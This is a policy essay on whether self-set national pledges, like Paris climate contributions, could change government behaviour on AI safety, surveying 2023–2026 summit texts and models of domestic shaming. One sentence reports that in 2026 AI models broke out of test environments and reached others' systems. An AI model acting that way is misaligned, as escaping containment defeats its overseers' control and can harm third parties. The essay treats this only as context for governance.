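# Which behavior-changing mechanisms of self-set pledges could work for national AI safety commitments

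## Self-set pledges and the problem of high compliance

A self-set pledge is a public international commitment whose content the pledging government chooses for itself. In an ordinary treaty, governments bargain over a common text and then owe one another what the text lays down. A government that makes a self-set pledge decides alone how much to promise, announces the promise, and answers to other governments only for what it announced. Climate policy has relied on such pledges since 2015, and governments have put looser promises about artificial intelligence into summit declarations. A national AI safety commitment is a pledge by a government about what it will do to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, for instance to fund the testing of new models. (Companies make AI safety pledges too, but those raise different questions.)

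Governments usually keep their international commitments. Critics argue that governments promise only what they already meant to do, and that keeping such a promise does not change their behavior. Defenders answer that even a modest pledge can lead to change because supporters at home can use it, other states can align with it, governments can learn from having it reviewed, and the next pledge can go further. Whether any of this could happen in AI safety depends on exactly how a pledge is meant to change behavior.

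### The Paris cycle

In a pledge-and-review system, states submit self-set pledges, others review them, and the states make new pledges at intervals. The model case is the *Paris Agreement*, which governments adopted in 2015 under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Every five years, each party must submit a self-set climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). *Shaming Paris* (Melnick and Smith 2025) discusses the British NDC of December 2020, in which Britain promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 68 percent from 1990 levels by 2030.

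After pledging, each party reports regularly on its emissions and its progress toward its NDC. Technical experts review the report and point out where the party could improve, and other governments discuss its progress. Every five years, starting in 2023, the parties assess their collective progress toward the treaty's goals in a "global stocktake". The result informs the next round of NDCs. Under Article 4.3, each new NDC "will represent a progression beyond" the party's current one.

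Parties to the Paris Agreement must submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving it. Lawyers disagree about how much more the treaty requires. *Nationally Determined Contributions Post-Global Stocktake* (Minnerop, 2025) argues that an NDC binds the state once submitted, and that the treaty's rules on information and comparability limit what a government can put in it. Even so, a government that misses its target risks little more than its reputation. The stocktake does not single out individual countries, and the committee that promotes compliance must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" manner.

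### Why high compliance may mean little

States mostly comply with agreements that nobody enforces, and in the early 1990s a group of political scientists and lawyers known as the "managerial school" drew an optimistic lesson from this. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, two of its leading members, held that governments seldom break agreements on purpose. They blamed most violations on ambiguous texts, weak administrative capacity and changes outside anyone's control, and they favored technical help, transparency and better ways of settling disputes over punishment.

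Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with their agreements but disputed that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They gave the example of a school district that cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. Even if concerts there and in a district that made no cuts both have few mistakes, rehearsals could still matter, because the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose what to promise, and they rarely spend years negotiating agreements that they expect to break. High compliance could therefore mean either that states keep whatever they promise or that they promise only what is easy to keep.

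The missing variable is difficulty. Downs and colleagues call it depth, meaning how far an agreement requires a state to depart from what it would have done otherwise. A shallow commitment requires little or no change. They explain why states might prefer shallow commitments with a model in which two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and consider equal cuts. Deeper cuts leave both better off, but the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. To sustain a cut of 5 percent, each state must threaten to punish a violation for two periods. Even a threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. States that cannot or will not punish one another can therefore sustain only small cuts, and they will comply with those almost perfectly.

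This reasoning applies with more force to self-set pledges than to the negotiated treaties it was developed for. In a negotiation, other governments at least push for more, whereas a government that writes its own pledge can commit only to what is easy without needing anyone's agreement. But the argument assumes that states are tempted to cheat while others cooperate. Where states only need to agree on a common way of doing things, they comply because deviating would gain them nothing, and punishment matters little. AI safety probably includes both kinds of problem. A state might like its rivals to slow down for testing while its own companies race ahead, but might gladly use a common format for reporting accidents.

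### Compliance and effect

Compliance is the degree to which a state does what it pledged. The effect of a pledge is the difference between what the state does with the pledge and what it would have done without it. Compliance and effect can differ widely. For example, imagine two states that would each spend 100 million dollars a year on AI testing without a pledge.

The cautious state pledges 90 and spends 100, so it complies fully, but its pledge has no effect because it would have spent 100 anyway. The ambitious state pledges 200 and spends 150, which is only three quarters of what it promised but 50 more than it would have spent without the pledge. Ranking the two by compliance would put the cautious state first, even though only the ambitious state's pledge increased spending. If governments expect praise for complying and criticism for falling short, the ranking also gives the ambitious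 state a reason to pledge 90 next time.

Bigger pledges are not necessarily better. In the formal model of Melnick and Smith, a "Brown" party that finds climate policy costly may set a high target that it does not intend to meet. It expects voters to believe that the rival "Green" party would try to meet the target, and to vote against that party to avoid the expense. A Green government may also set a high target to constrain a Brown successor. The pledge then affects policy years later, under a government that would not have chosen it. Neither the size of a pledge nor the record of compliance with it is enough to determine its effect.

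### Estimating what would have happened anyway

The two states' pledges and spending are, in principle, public. The baseline of 100 has to be estimated, because once a government has made a pledge, nobody can observe what it would have done without one.

Downs and colleagues suggest estimating what a state would have done without a treaty from either its situation when it signed or a projection of its earlier trend. They admit that both baselines are crude, and both fail when the world is changing for other reasons. The START treaty cut American and Soviet strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by about 40 percent, which looks deep against either baseline. But the Soviet Union soon dissolved, and nobody knows what its successor would have built without a treaty. Similarly, last year's AI testing budget is a poor guide to what a government would have spent next year without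 a pledge, after a new generation of models or an alarming incident.

Researchers can also compare states that pledged with states that did not. But the governments most willing to pledge often already care about the issue, so the two groups would differ even if pledges had no effect. Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, summarizes the skeptics' view that treaties "screen" states without constraining them.

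A more demanding approach is to trace the sequence of events inside governments. *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer 2025) studies collective goals, such as the 1.5°C limit on warming, rather than self-set pledges, but it describes the same difficulty. Governments tend to adopt goals that already have support, so the goal and the later policy may share a cause. The paper therefore looks for a costly policy change that departs from the expected trend, then checks whether the details fit the predictions of a particular mechanism. Simmons gives an example of such predictions. If treaties work by forcing an issue onto the national agenda, there should be cases where legislators took up a right only because they had to debate ratification, and the influence should be strongest where the executive otherwise has little control over what the legislature discusses.

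Laboratory games and survey experiments avoid the missing baseline because researchers randomly assign a pledge to some participants and compare them with the rest. But contributing in a game or answering a questionnaire is very different from setting a government's testing budget. Evidence from climate or arms control, whichever of these methods produced it, applies to AI only to the extent that the tested link also exists there.

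### Four mechanisms

Downs and colleagues concede that cooperation can deepen without much enforcement when something reduces the incentive to defect. They credit changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas with more cooperation than all dispute resolution and enforcement combined, but complain that nobody knows much about producing such changes on purpose. Defenders of self-set pledges propose mechanisms meant to reduce the incentive to defect, or to get results in areas where defection was never the main obstacle.

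Mobilization occurs when voters, organizations, legislators or officials use a pledge to press their own government to act. A public pledge gives people who want the policy a standard to hold the government to in parliament, in court or at elections, and their pressure makes ignoring them worse for the government than acting. Simmons developed this account for human rights treaties. In her theory, people mobilize when they value the right in question and think they can win. In Dai's *Why Comply?* (2005), the government's decision depends on how much electoral leverage its domestic constituencies have and how well informed they are. However, the treaties Simmons studied are binding law, and a declaration without legal force gives a court much less basis for ruling against the government. Pledges also have opponents. Duck of Minerva's *International Institutions Mobilize* (2013) highlights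 the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin's point that a policy has domestic losers as well as supporters.

A focal point is a number, rule or date that actors choose because each expects the others to choose it. The idea comes from *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), which gives the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each goes to the place that seems obvious enough for the other to think of it too, such as the lost-and-found counter if the store has only one. A pledge would work in this way if it made one option conspicuous, if governments came to expect one another to choose that option, and if they chose it because of that expectation. Their interests need not be identical. Schelling observes that even the party that least likes the obvious choice often accepts it, because failing to meet would be worse. Self-set pledges create no focal point, however,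 if each government chooses a different number.

Learning means that governments change policy because of what pledging, reporting and review reveal about risks, costs and methods. To write a pledge, officials must find out what their country is already doing. Reports then show what worked, reviewers compare countries, and governments adjust. Chayes and Chayes saw compliance in a similar way, with governments treating a shortfall as a problem to solve together. In a policy brief for the Stanley Foundation, Sabel and Victor apply a similar idea to Paris, calling for better pledges and for institutions that can assess "which policies actually work". Sabel and Zeitlin describe a general form of this approach, experimentalist governance, in which participants revise both the goals and the means in the light of experience. It suits problems whose solutions nobody can specify in advance, including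 many in AI safety.

Ratcheting is the repeated replacement of pledges by stronger ones. Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement sets this expectation but does not explain why a government would meet it. *Catalytic Cooperation* (Hale, 2018) offers a causal explanation. A few first movers act for their own reasons, which changes the costs and benefits for others. More states then find it worthwhile to join, and pledges rise as preferences shift. The journal version (Hale, 2020) lists three features of climate policy that make this possible: joint goods (action that benefits the world also benefits the state that takes it), differences in what states want, and returns that increase as more is done. If Hale is right, a shallow first pledge is less of a failure than it looks, since its effect may come in later rounds or in other countries. Evidence is needed to establish whether successive climate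 pledges have risen, and whether they rose for this reason.

### Four conditions of AI safety

Scholars worked out these chains for human rights, bargaining and the environment. AI safety differs from those fields in ways that could break them.

AI safety has a small constituency, meaning the people and organizations in a country that want a policy and will spend effort to get it. Nearly everyone would gain from a lower risk of catastrophe, but few people organize around it, while the costs of safety rules fall on a handful of companies with strong reason to organize. These companies develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They hold most of the expertise, know their systems better than any ministry does, and control much of the information that a reviewer would need. The technology also moves so fast that several generations of models can come and go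 within one five-year Paris cycle. Governments frame AI as a national security issue, treating it chiefly as a source of military and strategic advantage or threat. That gives them reasons to keep secrets and to worry about what a rival would gain from their restraint.

| Condition | Chain | Link under threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few organized supporters | Mobilization | From public pledge to domestic pressure: few groups notice a broken pledge or can make it costly |
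| Expertise held by companies | Learning | From report to review: officials cannot check what companies do not disclose |
| Fast progress | Ratcheting | From one pledge to the next: the technology outruns the pledge before its renewal |
| Fast progress | Focal points | From prominent number to stable expectation: a technical threshold soon loses its meaning |
| National security framing | Focal points | From expectation to matching action: states cannot see whether rivals follow the common rule |
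| National security framing | Learning | From national experience to shared knowledge: governments classify what they find |

The national security framing can also raise the baseline. A government that fears hostile uses of AI may test models thoroughly for its own protection, so it would fully comply with a pledge to test, but the pledge would hardly change its behavior. It would be much less likely to share its test results unprompted, so a pledge to share them could change more, even if the government kept it only in part.

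## What governments have pledged on AI safety so far

Governments have signed many texts on AI safety since 2023, but hardly any resemble an NDC. Most are joint statements in which no single state promises anything specific. The promises that outsiders could check come mostly from companies. Mobilization, learning and the other mechanisms would therefore have few specific national pledges to act on at present.

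Governments' promises about AI in general go back further, and *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted a Recommendation on AI that eight non-members also signed. The G20 based its own principles on it, and 193 countries signed UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. All three are political commitments without legal force. A Council of Europe convention would bind the states that ratify it, but none had done so by March 2026. Governments first treated severe risks from frontier AI as a separate diplomatic subject in November 2023, at a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park.

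### The summit texts

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, while accepting that national approaches might differ. The declaration sets no targets for governments to meet. The Bletchley summit's most lasting product was probably an international expert report on AI risks, which the governments backed there. It has since come out in successive editions.

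The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced two texts. In the ministerial statement, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out the threshold at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. They wanted proposals to discuss before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. China took part in the Seoul meeting but did not sign. The signatories took on this task jointly, so no government pledged to set its own threshold, and the Paris summit statement did not contain any.

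The other Seoul text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came from companies. Sixteen signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit explaining what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model it could not keep below that level. Some companies missed the publication deadline. In form, the commitments are the closest AI safety has come to a round of NDCs, because each company chose its own thresholds and promised a public document by a fixed date, but no government made a pledge.

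About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. The statement gave more space to access, jobs and energy use than to severe risks. Britain complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A year later, 88 countries and international organizations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, which set out voluntary initiatives, largely on spreading the benefits of AI.

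A missing signature is weak evidence that a text was demanding, because governments also refuse to sign over emphasis and politics. The Paris text required very little, yet two of the leading AI states did not sign it. The Bletchley and New Delhi signature lists do fit the reading Downs and colleagues might give, that everyone signs when a text requires nothing.

### Four initiatives in ten weeks

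In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and reached other people's systems. Diplomacy then sped up, with three new agreements or appeals and one proposal for another between 21 September and 30 November.

The first was the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The original list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission. The number of countries had grown to 21 a day later, when the Dutch government released the text. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

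The leaders asked companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. This is more an appeal than a pledge, because making testing mandatory requires a law, and the signatories did not promise to propose one, although they lead governments that can.

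The White House agreement followed on 29 September. Donald Trump and the heads of six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page text. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
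- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The text currently creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". It leaves open whether Congress or regulators will later codify these measures.

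This agreement goes by two names. Mascellino calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as do Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as does Londono (2026) in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. The two names almost certainly refer to one document, since Duball reports that the same six companies agreed to the same four points at the same White House meeting. The December deadlines are also linked to both names. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, attaches them to the Joint Commitment, while the White House statement that Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*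 attaches them to "the Accord".

The September text had no dates. The White House assigned the follow-up to a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, which adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force met the companies and they agreed on deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

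LaCasse calls these deadlines binding, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan calls the pledges voluntary, which seems more accurate. The steps are also easy to take. A company meets the December deadline by hiring an auditor, regardless of what the auditor gets to see, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had safety teams and worked with outside evaluators, so for them much of this may be a shallow commitment. Still, a vague text gained dates within about two months because it was officials' job to ask for them. None of the multi-government texts has an equivalent.

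On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security (a different text from the 2025 summit statement). The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to sign in both Washington and Paris. Microsoft and the French developer Mistral were among those that signed only in Paris.

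The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) is the most detailed of the joint texts. The signatories agree to work toward a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers commit to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training. Governments commit to offer whistleblowers secure channels for reporting systemic risks. The wording on liability and incident reporting is much looser. Governments only "recognize the need" for clear law on liability for large-scale damage, and the signatories will explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incident reporting would be useful.

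Governments and companies also use a shared "we" in this declaration when they commit to ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. If a French company ignored such a standard, it would be unclear whether the company, France or all eighteen signatories had broken the commitment, and a critic would struggle to blame any of them.

The last of the four initiatives is only a proposal, and nobody has signed it yet. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 chairmanship to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

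The table compares these instruments. Its last column covers the six states that Stanciuc lists as missing from the Call for Control.

| Instrument | Who signed | Who set the content | Measurable target | Deadline | Who reviews | What follows a failure | Leading AI states absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries, EU | Signatories jointly | None | None | Nobody | Nothing specified | None |
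| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | 27 countries, EU | Signatories jointly | None | Proposals on thresholds before the Paris summit | Nobody | Nothing specified | China |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | Companies with the British and South Korean governments; each company sets its thresholds | A published safety framework | Paris summit, February 2025 | No assigned reviewer | Nothing specified | No state signed |
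| Paris summit statement (2025) | About 60 countries | Signatories jointly | None | None | Nobody | Nothing specified | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | 88 countries and international organizations | Signatories jointly | None | None | Nobody | Nothing specified | None |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | Leaders of 21 countries, European Commission | Signatories jointly | None | None | Nobody | Nothing specified | All six, at launch |
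| White House Accord (September 2026) | Trump and six companies | White House and companies | Yes-or-no steps, such as hiring an auditor | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Internal team, external auditor, board committee | No penalty announced | All except the United States |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Nine governments, nine companies | Signatories jointly | None | None | Independent evaluators for models, nobody for governments | Nothing specified | United States, China, India |
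| Manchester Compact (proposed November 2026) | Nobody yet | Britain has proposed topics | Undecided | Britain aims for agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency | Undecided | Undecided | Not applicable |

Companies are still making new promises. In early December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others signed the Dumfries House Principles, a list of ten general principles that came out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse notes that it is unclear whether the principles are binding on anyone.

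### Looking for a real national pledge

None of these nine instruments is a self-set national pledge with a target, a date and a review. Seven are joint texts or proposals for joint texts. The other two have real deadlines, but companies made the promises in them. The closest to a national pledge is the whistleblower sentence in the Paris Declaration. A journalist could check in a year whether Canada or Japan offers a whistleblower channel. But all nine governments made this promise in the same words, with no date, and no one is responsible for asking them about it.

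Individual governments have made firmer promises outside these texts. Canada's 2024 budget set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for a national AI safety institute. The government answers to its own parliament for the money, but no foreign government reviews the spending. Of all the examples, this would take the least work to turn into a self-set pledge.

Promises to legislate have fared worse. Before the 2024 election, the British Labour Party promised binding regulation for the companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years later, Labour was in government but had not passed the law. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, 2026). The government wants a global compact and has put off its most concrete promise until other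 countries act. This may be sensible bargaining, but it leaves British voters without a deadline to hold the government to.

In the autumn of 2026, two smaller countries, the Netherlands and Norway, were making plans for AI safety. Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten backed a national AI safety institute, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026). Urke (2026), in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*, reported that Norway's government was working on an AI safety strategy. Either plan could become a pledge, but neither is one yet. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Norway and Britain also announced closer cooperation on computing power, defense, AI security and governance, again in shared wording.

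The European Union has gone beyond pledges and passed a binding law. Its AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Golpayegani and colleagues stress that an EU regulation binds private companies directly, without national laws to implement it. A pledge by Germany or Spain to require what the act already requires would therefore be a shallow commitment, but a pledge to pay for more inspectors could have an effect.

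Complete pledge-and-review systems exist for subjects close to AI safety. Members of the Open Government Partnership, an international body founded in 2011, write their own action plans for making government more open, and an independent mechanism reviews the results. Canada and the Netherlands have both used these plans to make promises about algorithms in public administration. In 2018 the European Commission published a Coordinated Plan on AI, which was mostly about investment and skills and asked member states to produce national AI strategies by mid-2019. Neither system covers severe risks from frontier AI, but both show that governments will write individual plans on AI-related matters when given a format and a deadline.

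### Proposals for pledge-and-review

Few writers appear to have worked out a pledge-and-review system for AI safety in detail. Most published proposals aim for common rules instead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty that would set a threshold of computing power above which developers need rigorous oversight. The treaty would also let a network of national safety institutes halt development if the risks were unacceptable. Governments that joined would have no say over what their obligations were.

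*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, keeps the review from pledge-and-review but replaces self-set pledges with a common standard. An international body would review whole states, much as under the Paris Agreement, and certify those whose domestic rules meet the standard. Certified states would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified ones, so a state that failed would lose market access. This deals directly with the enforcement problem that Downs and colleagues raised. But large economies would first have to agree on the standard, and in some years they have failed to agree on a summit statement.

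*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, proposes that states first agree on broad goals and procedures, then add specific obligations through later protocols. Climate policy took this route. Governments adopted the UNFCCC in 1992, tried negotiated targets in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and wrote self-set pledges into a treaty only in 2015, with the Paris Agreement. Twenty-three years is far too long for frontier AI, but governments could skip negotiated targets and move straight from a framework convention to self-set pledges.

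The Manchester Compact is the only current initiative whose form is still undecided, and all six leading AI states belong to the G20. Burnham's four topics could become another statement of shared principles. Britain could also ask each G20 member to bring its own pledge, for example on incident disclosure, with a deadline and a second meeting where the other members ask whether it was kept.

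## Mobilization: pledges as a tool for domestic supporters

Suppose Britain succeeds at the G20 and one member pledges to publish a report on every serious AI incident within 90 days. Two years later, it has published only some of the reports. For mobilization to work, someone in that country has to notice and publicize the missing reports, and enough people have to care for withholding them to hurt the government more than releasing them would. A government that expects this might publish on time, in which case the mechanism has worked without any protest.

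### The price of falling short

Melnick and Smith model the last step, in which a government weighs the cost of acting against the cost of public embarrassment. The government chooses a level of effort, a. Each unit of effort brings a benefit of 1. The total cost is λa²/2, so each unit costs more than the one before. On its own, the government stops at its ideal, a = 1/λ, where the cost of one more unit would equal its benefit.

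The country also has a pledge, y, which an earlier government may have made. Outsiders cannot observe effort exactly. They see a signal equal to a plus random noise, and if the signal falls below y they shame the government, which costs it σ. The noise follows a normal distribution with variance 1/β, so β measures the precision of monitoring. The probability of shaming is Φ(√β(y − a)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Leaving aside what other countries do, the government picks the a that maximizes

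a − λa²/2 − σΦ(√β(y − a)).

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the condition for the best effort:

λa = 1 + σ√β · φ(√β(y − a)).

Here φ is the normal density (the bell curve). The left side is the cost of a little more effort. The right side is the direct benefit, 1, plus the amount by which a little more effort lowers the expected cost of shaming. The pledge affects a only through this last term, without which a would be 1/λ. The examples below use λ = 1, so the government would choose a = 1 without a pledge, and anything above 1 is the effect of the pledge.

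| Case | Pledge (y) | Cost of shaming (σ) | Precision (β) | Effort (a) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong pressure, fair monitoring | 1.3 | 1 | 1 | 1.40 |
| Weak pressure | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.04 |
| Strong pressure, poor monitoring | 1.3 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.04 |
| Strong pressure, very high pledge | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

In the first case the government does slightly more than it promised, because a measurement error could get it shamed even if it did exactly what it pledged. Weak pressure and poor monitoring each remove nine tenths of the effect, so a powerful campaign group that can barely see what its government is doing achieves no more than a weak group that can see it fairly well. With a pledge of 4, shaming is almost certain at any level of effort the government would consider, so it makes only the effort it would have made anyway.

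Under perfect monitoring, the government either meets the pledge exactly or ignores it, and it meets any pledge between its ideal and (1 + √(2λσ))/λ. With λ = 1 and σ at only 0.1, that limit is about 1.45, so the government would meet a pledge of 1.3 in full. This is an effect of 0.30, compared with 0.04 from the same weak pressure under fair monitoring. This is probably the model's most useful result for a field with few campaigners. A small group can use a pledge to publish a named document by a named date, because nobody can dispute whether the document exists.

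This analysis adapts Melnick and Smith's model, in which they interpret σ as shaming by other countries, separate from any punishment by voters. Treating σ as pressure from domestic groups doesn't change the algebra, but it makes some of the assumptions less plausible. For example, the model applies the same shaming penalty to a near miss and a total failure, whereas journalists and campaigners would treat them very differently. The numbers in the table are illustrative because nobody has measured σ or β for an AI pledge.

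The model also includes an election after the government makes its pledge and before any effort is made. Suppose monitoring is perfect, a Green party has λ = 1, and a Brown party has λ = 2. Without a pledge, the Brown party would make an effort of 0.5. If its loss from shaming is at least 0.25, a Green government can pledge 1, its own ideal, and the Brown party will carry that out if it wins. If the loss is only 0.1, the most effort a Green government can get from the Brown party is about 0.82.

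The perverse case, in which the party opposed to action pledges more, arises when the parties care mostly about winning and shaming is expensive. With σ = 1 for both, the Brown party's best pledge is about 2.4, more than twice what even the Green party wants. A Green government would honor it to avoid shaming, while a Brown government would accept the shaming and do 0.5. The median voter wants about 0.67 and so has good reason to vote Brown. Melnick and Smith see something of this in Britain, where the Conservatives made an ambitious climate pledge in 2020 and then, under Rishi Sunak in 2023, delayed the policies needed to meet it. Sunak presented the party as the cheaper alternative to Labour. (Labour won anyway, in an election mostly about other things.)

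This trap would be harder to set with AI safety, because it requires voters who can tell the parties apart on the issue and who expect to pay for the policy themselves. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) report in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* that 51 percent of American adults agree with neither party on AI policy, and developers would be the first to pay for safety rules. Binding a successor looks more feasible, since it requires only that the successor dislike being shamed and doesn't depend on voters' attention.

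### How pledges and criticism move opinion

A government loses votes for breaking a pledge only if voters judge it against that pledge. Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, tested whether voters do this using survey experiments on American adults in late 2018. In the first experiment, some of the 2,230 participants read about a future in which the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 percent within ten years, while the others read that it had refused to join. Everyone then compared three policies: a 25 percent cut that would add 32 dollars to a household's monthly energy costs, a 10 percent cut that would add 10 dollars, and no action.

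The pledge raised the share who preferred the 25 percent cut to no action from 64 to 78 percent, and the share who preferred it to the cheaper 10 percent cut from 36 to 65 percent. It made no difference to the choice between the 10 percent cut and no action, presumably because both would have broken the pledge. Support for the 25 percent cut over no action rose by 19 points among Republicans and by 10 among Democrats, who started from a higher level.

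In a follow-up experiment that varied the size of the pledge, a low pledge made the weaker policy more acceptable. When the government had pledged only 10 percent, 28 percent of participants preferred the 25 percent cut to the 10 percent cut, 8 points fewer than with no pledge at all. Pledging too much also reduced support for the larger cut, from 65 percent when the pledge matched it to 57 percent when the pledge was 30 percent. If AI pledges work the same way, a government that promises to "support" model testing may make it harder to argue for requiring that testing.

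That comparison needs some caution because the participants read, next to each policy, whether it would honor or violate the pledge, while real voters have to learn this from someone else. Emissions cuts are also measured in percentages, so anyone can see that a 10% cut falls short of a 25% pledge, but AI safety has no such common unit.

In a separate set of experiments, reported in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz added criticism from other countries. They gave 2,884 Americans a scenario in which the United States had pledged to cut emissions by 25 percent and then passed laws that cut them by 25 percent, by 5 percent, or not at all. Half of the participants also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself. The table shows the share who approved of what the government did.

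| What the government did | Approval without shaming | Approval with shaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut 5 percent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut 25 percent, as pledged | 73% | 70% |

If no one criticized the government, it could get most of the available credit by making a fifth of the promised cut. Going from there to the full cut would raise its approval by only 9 points. If other countries criticized it only when it fell short, making the full cut instead of a fifth would raise approval by about 30 points. Criticism mattered most for partial compliance because people had mixed views of it. They already disapproved of doing nothing, and criticism of a government that had kept its promise persuaded few of them.

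Governments can limit the damage from shaming by responding to it. When the government in the scenario admitted that its critics were right, apologized and promised to do more, the 22-point loss from shaming shrank to 8 points. Telling other countries not to meddle helped much less and left a loss of 16 points. Tingley and Tomz point out that nobody knows how long the public would keep accepting apologies. In climate policy, a government that keeps apologizing will eventually face the same target with less time left. In AI, the model may be obsolete by the time the public loses patience with a late safety evaluation, and the government can apologize again when the next model's evaluation is late.

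Shaming also had different effects by party, lowering approval of the 5 percent cut by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. In an experiment with 2,878 people in January 2021, criticism from allies and from other countries had similar effects.

The finding about partial compliance seems the most likely to apply to AI, because most governments would probably comply only partially. They might fund an institute and test a few models, and they would expect credit for it. But these experiments measured how criticism affected people who had just read it, and many real voters never hear what foreign governments think of their own government. Tingley and Tomz say that the effect on approval of particular politicians might be smaller than on approval of a policy. The criticism also has to be simple enough for a headline. Readers can tell that a country fell short if it promised to cut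 emissions by 25 percent and cut them by 5, but most wouldn't know whether testing four models out of nine, with limited access, was good.

### Where shaming works

Astrid Dannenberg, David Victor and two colleagues surveyed more than 800 diplomats and scientific experts who had registered for the annual UN climate conferences. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, 77 percent agreed with using the Paris transparency rules to compare countries' efforts, and 57 percent expected naming and shaming to have a substantial effect on climate policy in their own country. Respondents most confident in that effect tended to come from democracies with strong institutions, a worried public and ambitious pledges, as in much of Europe. The researchers expect shaming to be least effective where democratic institutions are weak, as in China.

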